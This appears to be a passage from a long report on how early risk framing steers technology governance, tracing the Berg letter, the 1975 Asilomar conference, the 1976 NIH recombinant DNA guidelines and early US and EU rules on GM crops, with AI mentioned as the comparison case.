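# How early public framing of a new technology's risks steers its later governance: genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI

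## What a risk frame is and how an early one could last

A risk frame is the way scientists, companies, officials and journalists describe what could go wrong with a new technology, and therefore what should be done about it. For example, people can describe the same bacterium carrying a gene from another species in different ways that may all be true. A biologist can describe it as a possible laboratory accident, which a safety committee would try to prevent by requiring sealed rooms and trained staff. A company lawyer can describe it as a commercial product, which the agency that already tests drugs or pesticides could test too. A campaigner can describe it as interference with nature. Laboratory inspections can't resolve that objection, so the decision would fall to a parliament, which might ban the technology.

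Genetic engineering in the 1970s, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of billionths of a metre) around 2000 and AI today all reached a wide public with descriptions of this kind. If early descriptions tend to last, the current argument over how to describe AI's dangers matters a good deal. The two older technologies offer some evidence on whether they do, since decades of law, funding and public argument have followed their early descriptions.

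### What a frame contains

The usual definition comes from *Framing*, by the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993). To frame something is to select some aspects of it and make them more salient, so that the audience is more likely to notice and remember them. The selection promotes a definition of the problem, a diagnosis of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy, and often all four. Entman's example is American foreign news during the cold war, which presented civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral wrong and American support for the other side as the remedy.

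A risk frame is a way of describing a technology's danger that selects a harm, its cause, who is responsible and a fitting remedy. In the laboratory-accident frame, the harm is infection, the cause is an organism's escape, the researcher is responsible and the remedy is containment. This frame leaves out who owns the organism, how it affects farmers' incomes and whether anyone should make it at all. Entman considers what a frame omits as important as what it includes, because readers can hardly consider an alternative they never encounter.

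A frame differs from a forecast, a slogan and a policy. "One laboratory worker in ten thousand will catch an infection from a modified bacterium each year" is a forecast. A count of infections can show that it is wrong, but can't refute the decision to count infections and leave out farm incomes, which is the frame. A slogan is only a phrase, though it can convey a whole frame, as can "grey goo", the name for an imagined disaster in which self-replicating machines consume the living world. A policy is what an authority does, and people with opposed frames can back the same one. A company that wants customers to trust its modified seeds and a campaigner who would prefer no such seeds at all may both support compulsory testing.

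Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and politics, uses a broader concept than the frame, called the sociotechnical imaginary. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) quotes her 2015 definition: "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people expect science and technology to help bring about. *Shaping the future* (Hendricks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne) describes an earlier version, from 2009, which was about how national science projects fit a country's idea of itself. An imaginary needs many believers and some institutions behind it, while a single speech can contain a frame. The two are connected, since officials who picture their country growing rich on biotechnology will probably count delay among the dangers.

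### Early control, late knowledge

Descriptions matter most when facts are scarce, and with a new technology that is also when rules are easiest to change. In 1980, David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* as writing that, early on, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling the technology. By the time the consequences are clear, control has become "costly and slow".

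Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, goes through Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 engineers and governments could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but nobody could foresee smog or the trouble with lead in petrol. Today everyone can see the effects, but so many other things depend on the car that changing it means changing them too. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. Croy objects that keeping decisions correctable costs money, and that the same ignorance prevents anyone from estimating how much. For example, nobody in 1908 could have budgeted for monitoring air pollution they didn't foresee.

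The dilemma also has exceptions. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists kinds of risk that rich democracies have managed fairly well. Some come from new technologies that cause harm in familiar ways, such as through known pollutants. Others come from systems designed with many precautions, like civil aviation, or from research done before anyone sells a product. Governments have struggled more with capabilities that are diffuse and hard to define. This suggests one reason a particular frame might win early. Describing genetic engineering as a laboratory hazard places it among the risks that institutions already know how to handle, and officials who must decide with little evidence may well prefer that description.

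### Path dependence and lock-in

Early choices matter largely because they become harder to change later. Path dependence is a process in which early events narrow later options because each step makes the next step in the same direction easier. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, took the idea from economics, where W. Brian Arthur had identified four conditions that produce it: setup costs are high, people improve with practice, each user gains when others make the same choice, and people try to back the option they expect to win. Regulation plausibly meets all four conditions. A biosafety office costs money to open, its staff learn one set of procedures, companies save money when every country requires the same tests, and investors plan around the rule they expect to survive.

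Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers have no preference for left or right. A small event, perhaps a dog running into the road, puts a few more of them on one side. Others follow, and eventually everyone drives there. In Arthur's formal model, the same thing can happen even when people have preferences. Some buyers like technology B better than technology A by an amount *d*, while every earlier buyer of a technology adds *s* to its value. Once A leads by more than *d/s* buyers, even those who prefer B will buy A, and nobody buys B again. With *d* = 4 and *s* = 1, a lead of five is enough.

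This is lock-in, the state in which a frame, rule or institution persists because changing it is harder than keeping it, even when people know of better options. A small subsidy for B no longer helps, because it would have to close the whole gap. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, found that lock-in can even get worse when buyers form rational expectations about what later buyers will choose.

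Some economists doubt that lock-in to an inferior option is common. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that where a better option exists, investors can profit by backing it until it wins, so markets mostly correct the mistakes worth correcting. Critics have also disputed the standard examples, including the claim that the QWERTY keyboard beat a superior rival. Pierson replies that even if the argument holds for keyboards, it applies poorly to politics. Nobody can patent a better institution, and a politician who faces re-election in two years would bear the burden of a switch while a successor got the benefit. Legislators also often make their rules hard to repeal deliberately, so that opponents cannot undo them after the next election.

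Pierson extends the argument from institutions to beliefs, which makes it relevant to frames. People who deal with a complicated and opaque subject tend to absorb information that fits their existing mental map and filter out the rest. They also share the map with colleagues, which makes abandoning it socially difficult. Entman makes a similar argument about words. Once a term is widely accepted, a speaker who uses another one risks losing credibility or not being understood. Both arguments are mainly theoretical, and neither indicates how many years a frame is likely to last.

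### The urn

The Pólya urn, which Pierson uses as an illustration, shows how much an early advantage could matter. A very large urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. In a debate about modified organisms, the red balls could stand for people who describe them as a laboratory hazard and the black balls for people who describe them as interference with nature. Each newcomer to the debate copies a speaker picked at random.

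If *r* of the *n* balls are red, the next draw is red with probability *r/n*. The expected number of red balls afterwards is *r* + *r/n*, out of *n* + 1, which is again a share of *r/n*. So the expected final share always equals the present share. At the start it is 1/2. If the first draw is red, the urn holds two red balls out of three, and the expected final share rises to 2/3. A red draw from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls raises it only to 51/101, or about 50.5%.

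| Starting urn | Expected final red share after one red draw | Chance that red ends with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 red, 1 black | 2/3 (66.7%) | 75% |
| 50 red, 50 black | 51/101 (50.5%) | about 54% |

In this model, "early" means that few people have spoken yet. A technology can be decades old in the laboratory and still be early in public debate. Luck also plays a large role in the model. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share between all black and all red is equally likely, so a frame can become dominant without having any merit that the others lacked.

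The urn model omits outside shocks, such as an accident that adds a thousand black balls overnight. It also has no way to remove balls, although governments sometimes reverse course deliberately, as Britain did when it adopted metric units. All balls carry equal weight, whereas a research agency with a budget has more influence than a letter to a newspaper. The model also omits backlash, a flaw it shares with some scenarios of gradual AI catastrophe. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises those scenarios for including only feedback that reinforces the trend and none from people who organise against it.

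Page (2006) objects in *Path Dependence* that the urn model ignores the order of draws. Only the counts matter, so red, red, black leaves the urn in the same state as black, red, red. In real institutions order probably does matter, because an agency that exists before a scare can claim it as part of its existing work, while an agency founded afterwards takes its whole mission from it. Page also shows that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for path dependence. Constraints can produce it too, because whatever takes up a limited budget or space keeps alternatives out.

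### Routes from description to rule

A risk frame affects governance only if it changes what governments and researchers do. It could do this in at least five ways, and the effect is likely to last longer in some than in others.

An early frame could last by shaping the agenda, the short list of questions that officials and journalists treat as open. Entman observed that before the 1991 Gulf War, American news offered two remedies for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait: war soon, or sanctions first and war probably later. Journalists did not find negotiation newsworthy, so it won few supporters, and politicians therefore felt no pressure to discuss it. Page's point about constraints also applies here, since a legislative committee has only so many days of hearings, and spending one on laboratory leaks leaves less time for seed patents.

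An early frame probably lasts longest when it is written into a legal definition. Every regulation needs a trigger, the fact that brings something under the rule, and the frame influences which fact legislators choose. If they think the method of genetic engineering is dangerous, they will write a process-based rule, which applies because of how an organism was made. If they think only the result can be dangerous, they will write a product-based rule, which applies because of what the organism is or does. Companies then hire staff and design products around the trigger, which gives them a reason to keep it even if they opposed it at first.

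Research funding can also make an early risk frame last, though less visibly. When a funding agency calls for studies of one hazard, laboratories buy the equipment to study it and train students in the methods. A few years later there is far more evidence about that hazard than about related ones, and people can mistake this imbalance for a real difference between the hazards.

The evidence on public attitudes differs because psychologists can run experiments. In the best-known one, which Entman describes, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. The cautious programme was chosen by 72% of people when they were told it would save 200, but by 22% when they were told that 400 would die, which is the same outcome. The effect is large, but people were answering on the spot about an imaginary disease, and an attitude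 has to last longer than that to affect legislation. Entman also warns that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced the audience.

People carry a frame from one technology to the next by analogy. Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News (2005) describes three national framings of biotechnology. The United States treated it as a set of products, Britain as a process, and Germany as a programme, meaning a wider social and political project. *Framing nanotech*, a post on the nanotechnology blog Soft Machines, then asked which of these three framings regulators should apply to nanotechnology. The question is reasonable, but its possible answers had all been developed for biotechnology.

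### The causal test

A frame that came before a law did not necessarily cause it. For each outcome in the chapters that follow, we should ask whether it would have differed if another frame had come first, and whether interests, events or national institutions explain it equally well.

National political habits and commercial interests are serious rival explanations for what framing appears to cause. Jasanoff's *In the democracies of DNA* (2005) compares Britain, Germany and the United States and finds systematic differences in how they handle abortion, assisted reproduction, stem cells and genetically modified crops and foods. Abortion law is much older than genetic engineering. If the same national pattern appears there, each country's political habits may have produced both its way of talking about GM crops and its way of regulating them, and the frame would be more a result of those habits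 than a cause of the regulation. Similarly, a company may adopt whichever description suits the rule it already wanted.

Pierson admits that such arguments are hard to test because there are many variables and few cases, and recommends careful counterfactuals and attention to the intermediate stages. This means looking for drafts, testimony and budget documents in which officials adopt the frame's definition of the harm before the decision, and for places where the frame was different but the interests were much the same. Reading the frames alone is not enough. Oldenburg and Papyshev, for instance, analyse one manifesto-style text from each of three camps in the AI debate, which is good evidence of what each camp wants governments to do but weak evidence that any government did it for that reason.

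Page distinguishes processes in which the past changes the next outcome from those in which it also changes the long-run outcome. The gold strike near Sutter's Mill affected where Americans moved in the 1850s, but people from Ohio would probably have reached California eventually without it. An early frame could likewise determine how a technology is regulated for its first ten years without affecting how it is regulated in the fortieth year.

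### Timeline

Biologists first joined DNA from different species in 1972. They met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to set conditions for such experiments, and the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976. The White House divided biotechnology products among existing agencies in 1986, while the European Community adopted a separate directive for genetically modified organisms in 1990. American farmers began planting GM crops on a large scale in 1996. The European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004, and the United States announced a case against it at the World Trade Organization on 13 May 2003 (Jasanoff 2008, *Trading Uncertainties*). In nanotechnology, K. Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* introduced grey goo. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, and that April *Wired* published the computer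 scientist Bill Joy's warning about self-replicating machines. Congress passed a nanotechnology research act in late 2003, and Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering published their report on the field's risks in July 2004.

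## Recombinant DNA: how the first debate was limited to laboratory safety

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources in the laboratory. A bacterium that takes it up copies the new DNA every time it divides. In the 1970s people worried that someone might create a dangerous microbe by accident or a weapon on purpose, that biologists might learn to redesign human beings, and that companies might build an industry before anyone else had a say in it. By 1976 the US government had detailed rules to prevent the accidental creation of dangerous microbes but had done little about the other worries. The records of how this happened are unusually good and include tapes of the main meeting.

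### The letters of 1973 and 1974

The worry about accidents began with one planned experiment. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, wanted to combine bacterial DNA with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz hoped to grow the result in the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, some strains of which live in the human gut. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned Berg to object. Pollack had some reason for concern, because SV40 had contaminated batches of polio vaccine given to several million people, although researchers had found no rise in cancer among them. Berg postponed the *E. coli* part of the experiment and never resumed it.

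In June 1973, biologists who studied DNA and RNA met in New Hampshire for a Gordon Conference, a small, informal research meeting. Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, reported that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had joined two plasmids (small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another), each carrying resistance to a different antibiotic. Two researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, for a discussion of the hazards. On the last morning, after about half an hour of discussion, those still there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a study committee. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, notes that younger scientists were also raising broad social questions, but Singer and Söll's letter to the Academy concentrated on the danger to laboratory workers and the public.

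The Academy put Berg in charge of the committee at Singer's suggestion, and he picked the other members, who met with him in April 1974. According to Time's *Doomsday*, Berg was shocked that some of the scientists asking Cohen for plasmids were planning the same kind of tumour virus experiment that he had given up. That July the committee and several colleagues, eleven people in all, published what became known as the Berg letter (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*).

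"Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules", a letter published in 1974, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. Type 1 meant building plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that they lacked. Type 2 meant joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or to other viral DNA. Both types were worrying because biologists grew recombinant DNA in *E. coli*, which can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease, so a new gene might spread from a laboratory into people, animals or plants. The signatories also urged caution, but not a halt, with ordinary animal DNA, since much of it contains sequences that also occur in tumour viruses. They admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

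This short letter contains every element of the laboratory-accident frame. The signatories proposed safety experiments, an international meeting of "involved scientists", and guidelines from a new committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research. These remedies also left the next discussion of the problem to researchers and a research funder. The signatories could instead have asked Congress for a public commission, as Senator Walter Mondale had proposed for the life sciences in 1968.

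Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as universally observed.

### Who came to Asilomar, and what they discussed

The international meeting took place at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg took suggestions but decided the final invitation list himself. It included about 90 Americans and 60 people from twelve other countries, all of whom Fredrickson describes as part of the elite of molecular biology. Sixteen journalists attended after promising to file no stories until the meeting ended. The list of participants includes scientists from Merck, General Electric and the drug company Searle, although nobody attended as an organisation's representative. Philippe Kourilsky, one of the French participants, later regretted that there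 were no ecologists with a global view.

Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who taught students, including Mertz, about the medical, eugenic and military uses of gene manipulation, came close to attending Asilomar. According to Yi, the head of one of the conference's working groups asked Signer about the risks of mixing bacterial DNA with that of higher organisms. Signer offered to talk about eugenics and the control of research, but was not invited. Signer's allies in Science for the People, an organisation of left-wing scientists, sent an open letter asking that the moratorium continue until the public could take part. Participants received copies on the third morning but never formally discussed the letter. The organisers may not be solely to blame for the group's absence. One member, Jonathan King, later said it would have been "a set-up" to have one left-winger at a conference of 150 people.

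David Baltimore, a virologist on the organising committee, opened the meeting by taking two subjects off the agenda. One was the genetic engineering of humans, because it involved values and politics that might obscure the technical discussion. Berg had already taken the same position in private. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* (Brandt, 2025) quotes a letter to Berg from Kenneth Quade, a citizen of Pembine, Wisconsin, asking whether scientists could produce human life entirely in the laboratory by 1980. Berg replied that such matters were "not the subject of the conference".

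The other was biological weapons. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) quotes Baltimore telling the participants that recombinant DNA was possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare, but that the meeting was not designed to deal with this. The working group on plasmids, which included Richard Novick, a campaigner against biological weapons, disagreed. It had written that military use was perhaps the greatest hazard of all, and it wanted the conference to call for a treaty banning it. The organisers left this out of their draft. On tapes of the last session, the historian Susan Wright heard participants repeatedly try to add that some experiments were too dangerous to do under any circumstances. Most people accepted a compromise from Berg, which turned an objection to how the organisms might be used into a statement that certain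 experiments should not be done with the containment "available today".

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade President Nixon to abandon biological weapons in 1969, might have made the case for discussing weapons better than anyone. Cobb found no sign in Meselson's papers or Berg's that anyone considered inviting him. Even so, it is hard to show that leaving out weapons changed what governments did. The Soviet Union had begun a secret weapons programme using recombinant DNA before the conference met. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, came into force a month after the conference, and its members agreed in 1980 that it covered recombinant DNA.

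The discussions also left out commercial use, although some participants knew a good deal about it. A few weeks before the Berg letter, the *New York Times* had reported that bacteria might one day make insulin. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, four months after both men had signed the letter. Berg knew about the application, and Yi cites Cobb's view that Berg feared publicity about it would derail the talks on safety. Robert Helling, who had worked on one of the original experiments and refused to sign away a claim to be a co-inventor, asked Cohen about the patent at Asilomar and got no answer. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in June 1975, began by stating correctly that the techniques had as yet no practical application, but it did not mention the pending patent.

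The organisers probably narrowed the agenda partly to protect their own research and partly because their time and expertise were limited. Some evidence for the first motive comes from the third evening, when a panel of lawyers explained to the scientists how courts might hold them liable for an accident. One lawyer suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over their experiments. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to unite. The organisers also had only three and a half days, and the working group on animal viruses arrived without having drafted its report. The organisers were molecular biologists, and laboratory hazards were the part of the problem they knew most about.

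The most useful idea of the week came from Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, who urged the participants to use microbes that could not survive outside the laboratory. Some scientists stayed up that night designing a safer virus for carrying DNA. On the last morning, an overwhelming majority agreed with Brenner that work should resume "with appropriate safeguards". When Berg called for a vote on the whole statement, four or five people opposed it, including Cohen, the Stanford geneticist Joshua Lederberg, and James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure.

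### The 1976 Guidelines

The NIH's new advisory committee first met the day after the Asilomar conference ended, and adopted the conference's provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. It then spent more than a year writing permanent rules, which the NIH released on 23 June 1976. Of the committee's fourteen members in July 1976, excluding the executive secretary, eight had been at Asilomar. Only one of the fourteen, a professor of public affairs, came from outside biology and medicine. This is strong evidence that the conference's description of the danger shaped the rules, because many of the same people wrote both. However, the Asilomar statement would have allowed research under less strict conditions than the NIH rules did, according to the Federal Register's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*.

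The Guidelines relied on two kinds of barrier. Physical containment keeps organisms inside the laboratory through careful technique, special equipment and restricted access. Biological containment uses organisms that would probably die if they escaped. The levels below follow Singer (1977), *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*. P stands for physical containment and EK for *E. coli* K-12, a strain that had been kept in laboratories since the 1920s and does not normally colonize the human gut.

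| Level | What the NIH required |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard practice for handling microbes |
| P2 and P3 | Increasingly strict equipment and procedures, such as safety cabinets and air pressure below that of the rest of the building |
| P4 | An isolated facility designed for maximum containment |
| EK1 | K-12 with a plasmid or virus that rarely spreads to other bacteria |
| EK2 | A genetically weakened version, with laboratory tests showing that no more than about one in 10⁸ would keep the added DNA alive outside |
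| EK3 | An EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates |

Physical and biological containment back each other up, since using a weakened microbe matters most when someone has made a mistake with the equipment. If a technician spills a million weakened bacteria down a sink, and one in 10⁸ can survive with its recombinant DNA, the expected number of survivors is 10⁶ × 10⁻⁸, or 0.01. About one such accident in a hundred would leave any bacteria alive.

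The committee matched each experiment to a P level and an EK level according to where the added DNA came from and how well scientists had characterised it. The safeguards had to be at least as strict as those for the most hazardous parent organism. The committee deliberately set them high at first and planned to lower them as evidence came in. DNA from humans and other primates needed some of the strictest conditions because it was the most likely to carry viruses that infect people. A laboratory working with a random collection of DNA fragments from adult primate tissue could combine P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3. In practice it had to use P4, because nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval by January 1977.

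The NIH banned some experiments altogether. Scientists could not use DNA from the more dangerous pathogens, clone the genes for very powerful toxins, or give microbes a drug resistance that would compromise treatment. They could not release any organism containing recombinant DNA into the environment. They also needed special permission to grow more than ten litres of a culture known to make a harmful product. The last two rules affected farming and industry, but dealt only with the risk that something might escape. The NIH had no rule about who should own the organisms or profit from them.

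Two features of these rules mattered later. The NIH defined a recombinant DNA experiment by its method, the joining of DNA segments outside a living cell, which made the rules process-based. The rules also bound only recipients of NIH funding. The Congressional Research Service (1982) records that other federal agencies soon agreed to impose them on the researchers they funded, but private companies remained free to ignore them. This gap came less from treating the risk as a laboratory hazard than from the signatories' decision in 1974 to ask the NIH for rules, since a legislature could have required everyone to follow containment measures.

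### The older argument about remaking humans

Brandt shows that scientists had publicly discussed eugenics and human cloning for a decade before the debate over genetic engineering narrowed to laboratory accidents. In 1962 the Ciba Foundation brought 27 scientists to London to discuss *Man and His Future*. One of them, the geneticist Hermann Muller, wanted women to choose sperm from eminent men, and elsewhere predicted copies of people like Einstein and Lincoln. Lederberg wrote about human cloning in academic journals and about the new biology in a weekly column for the *Washington Post*. In 1968 a National Academy of Sciences panel reported that people should encourage eugenic thinking "notwithstanding tragic errors of the past".

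Politicians had taken an interest too. When Mondale proposed his commission on the ethical and social questions raised by biology, Lederberg and another Nobel laureate, Arthur Kornberg, told senators they opposed it. But in 1971 Watson warned a committee of the House of Representatives not to leave cloning to scientists and doctors alone. The fear of a laboratory accident was also older than the Berg letter. In 1971 the Australian virologist Macfarlane Burnet had called for a worldwide halt to research on the genetics of dangerous microbes.

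The organisers of Asilomar therefore joined an argument that was already well under way. In the urn model described earlier, they added their ball to a large collection, and the model gives no reason to expect that to make much difference. But they had three advantages that the model leaves out. They could stop the experiments themselves, a funding agency was willing to enforce a rule, and their requests, unlike concerns about the future of humanity, could be written as laboratory rules that a safety officer could check.

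In West Germany, a translation of the Ciba discussions appeared in 1966, and the sociologist Friedrich Wagner and others compared Muller's and Lederberg's plans with Nazi eugenics. In the mid-1970s, working mostly in private, German officials and scientists nevertheless wrote laboratory guidelines much like the American ones. In 1978, doctors in Britain announced the first birth after in vitro fertilisation. To many Germans, embryos in a dish made the genetic modification of humans look like a real prospect. The argument of the 1960s returned with new participants, including feminists, environmentalists and opponents of nuclear power. In 1984 the West German parliament set up a commission on the opportunities and risks of gene technology, which worked for more than two years.

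German molecular biologists kept asking the public to separate their work on microbes from cloning and embryo research, and dismissed the wider fears as science fiction. But as Brandt points out, the critics were often repeating what leading scientists had predicted twenty years before. Treating recombinant DNA as a matter of laboratory safety had therefore led to similar rules in Germany and the United States, but not to a similar public debate. The memory of Nazi eugenics is the obvious reason for the difference. Americans had not forgotten the older argument either. In March 1977 protesters chanting "We shall not be cloned" took over the stage at a National Academy of Sciences forum on recombinant DNA. But by then most of the political argument in the United States was about biohazards and whether scientists should regulate themselves.

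### Cambridge reopens the question

The best-known American challenge came from Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory. Some of Harvard's own scientists objected, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci backed them. The city council held its first hearing on 23 June 1976, the day the NIH released its Guidelines. After a second hearing in July, the council called for a three-month halt to P3 and P4 experiments in the city, and later extended the halt.

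The city then appointed a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, whose members included an engineer, a doctor and a philosopher of science, but no molecular biologist. They questioned scientists on both sides for several months. In January 1977 they recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH's rules, with some extra precautions and a city committee to oversee it. The council passed an ordinance along these lines in February. Residents without training in the field had understood the dispute well enough to reach a moderate decision. This is some evidence against the view that public involvement would have meant a ban, but it is only one case, in a city with many university graduates.

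The city had asked the board about public health, and the board answered that question. Cambridge changed who made the decision but kept the Asilomar conference's definition of the issue. The ordinance, like the conference, did not address patents, weapons or the alteration of human beings.

Unlike the NIH, the city could regulate private companies. The council added rules for commercial work in 1981, and the biotechnology company Biogen opened laboratories there soon afterwards. Many others followed, and the district around MIT became one of the world's main centres of the industry. Companies had strong reasons to be near Harvard and MIT, whose professors had helped to found several of them, including Biogen. They may also have liked having a clear local rule and a permit to show their neighbours. Strict local rules did not drive the industry away, but it is much less clear whether they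 attracted it.

### The dispute over Asilomar's legacy

Berg remained proud of the conference. In 2008 he wrote that it had allowed geneticists to "push research to its limits without endangering public health". Fifty years after the meeting, Imperiale and Casadevall also call it a success in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (2025). They point out that even companies with no NIH funding followed the Guidelines voluntarily, and that the research led to human insulin, vaccines and many other products.

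Scientists did not always follow the NIH rules. In early 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned rat insulin genes in a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that after learning of the mistake, they studied the clones for some weeks more before destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Scientists seem to have complied better with a short moratorium than with detailed rules during a commercial race.

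Others thought that the exercise was unnecessary. Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, demanded at Asilomar that the moratorium end, and by 1976 he was asking whether the dangers were imaginary. Despite their praise, Imperiale and Casadevall agree that the fears were "greatly overstated". Nobody has traced an epidemic to a recombinant microbe. Fredrickson, who issued the Guidelines as director of the NIH, considers this argument unfair because the participants could not have known in 1975 how things would turn out.

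The critics have a better argument that does not depend on hindsight. Two British bacteriologists, Ephraim Anderson and William Smith, presented experiments at Asilomar suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. Anderson also asked the scientists who had drafted the strictest proposals which of them had experience with organisms that cause epidemics, and they conceded that they had too little. A meeting in 1977 concluded that K-12 was not likely to become a dangerous pathogen. A conference with more specialists in infectious disease might therefore have worried less about this strain. The argument is weaker for tumour viruses, because scientists in 1975 knew far less about how they caused cancer. Caution was also fairly easy to correct, as the NIH began relaxing the rules within three years.

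Other critics object to who took part. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private". In *CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argue that the scientists reduced the question to the risks they knew best, which left the public to defer to them or seem ignorant. In their view, the later fight over GM crops, with its boycotts, wrecked field trials and trade disputes, reopened everything that Asilomar had excluded. Wright's work on the tapes supports the claim that the scientists narrowed the question, because it shows the organisers resisting attempts to broaden their statement.

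The link to distrust of GM crops is much weaker. The scientists at Asilomar did set aside the deliberate release of modified organisms, but the NIH banned it the following year. Farmers didn't plant GM crops on a large scale until about twenty years later, and many of the angriest opponents lived in countries where few people had followed the American conference. West Germans argued openly about values, eugenics and the domination of nature from the 1960s onwards, yet their debate in the 1980s was more hostile than the American one. If excluding such questions were the main cause of distrust, the German debate should have been less hostile. The narrower claim that exclusion gave opponents a legitimate grievance is more plausible.

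There is firmer evidence of an effect on how companies made drugs. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976 and wanted bacteria to produce human insulin. Rival groups planned to clone the natural human gene, which required a P4 laboratory. Genentech instead paid chemists to build an artificial gene from its chemical components. This gene avoided the strictest rules because it contained no unknown fragments of human or viral DNA, the hazard those rules addressed. Arthur Riggs, one of the scientists who did the work, later said that the recombinant DNA controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan". The company's researchers had bacteria making insulin by September 1978.

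For the fiftieth anniversary meeting in February 2025, *The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology*, the organisers chose a broader agenda that included biological weapons and organisms designed to live outside the laboratory.

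## Genetically modified crops: how a description of risk became a legal category

The laboratory rules of 1976 were of little use for crops, because they relied on containment and crops grow in open fields. By the mid-1980s companies wanted to plant and sell the kind of organism that the NIH had at first forbidden researchers to release, and governments had to decide which laws would apply. An inspector can't decide whether a sack of seed should be regulated from a general warning that engineered organisms may spread and can't be recalled. Lawmakers therefore had to turn the warning into a regulatory trigger, such as whether a plant makes its own pesticide or whether a scientist inserted DNA into it. American officials mostly chose triggers based on the product and its use, while European ministers chose one based on how the organism was made.

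### The rules of 1986 and 1990

In spring 1984 the Reagan administration asked a group of agencies whether existing laws could cover genetically engineered products. They answered in the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986). The framework acknowledged the worry about releasing living things, and noted that some engineered microbes might "reproduce, proliferate, and become established". But it described the new techniques as an extension of older ones that could make "similar or identical products". It concluded that existing laws were mostly adequate, with some extra requirements for microbes. A product's use would determine which agency regulated it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would handle food and medicines, the Environmental Protection Agency microbial pesticides, and the Department of Agriculture plants.

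The officials also had practical reasons to rely on existing laws, which could protect the public sooner than new ones. No single statute seemed likely to suit both vaccines and seeds. The officials also said they wanted to avoid "impeding the growth of an infant industry", and the White House (1986) predicted when it announced the policy that biotechnology would become a major industrial force.

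Four years later, the Council of the European Communities began with much the same worry. The preamble to its *Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (1990) stated that organisms released into the environment may reproduce and cross frontiers, with effects that may be irreversible. The directive defined a genetically modified organism as one whose genetic material has changed "in a way that does not occur naturally by mating and/or natural recombination". Releasing or selling such an organism required prior consent, unless another Community law already provided a similar environmental assessment. One annex listed techniques that counted as genetic modification, starting with recombinant DNA. Another exempted mutagenesis, in which breeders use chemicals or radiation to cause random changes in a plant's own DNA.

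Krinke (2018), in *GMO directive*, traces the exemption's history through the drafts. In 1988 the Community's Economic and Social Committee proposed that plants made by mutagenesis should not count as genetically modified, since breeders had long experience with them. The Council instead counted them as genetically modified but exempted them from the directive. It gave no reason, although it also added a recital about techniques with a "long safety record". Krinke, who writes for the French campaign group Inf'OGM, suggests another possible motive, that breeders had already crossed mutant plants into so many varieties that nobody could have found them all. Either way, the Council based the exemption on familiarity or convenience, not on a finding that gene transfer was more dangerous.

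The list of techniques also identifies recombinant DNA methods by referring to a 1982 Council recommendation on laboratory work. The category that biologists had drawn around their own experiments in the 1970s, and that the Asilomar conference had made famous, thus became part of a law on crops.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) replaced the first directive in October 2002 and kept its definition of a genetically modified organism, adding only an exception for human beings. Legislators now named the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that governments may act against a risk before scientists have established it. They also required monitoring plans and public consultation, and told governments to phase out certain antibiotic resistance genes.

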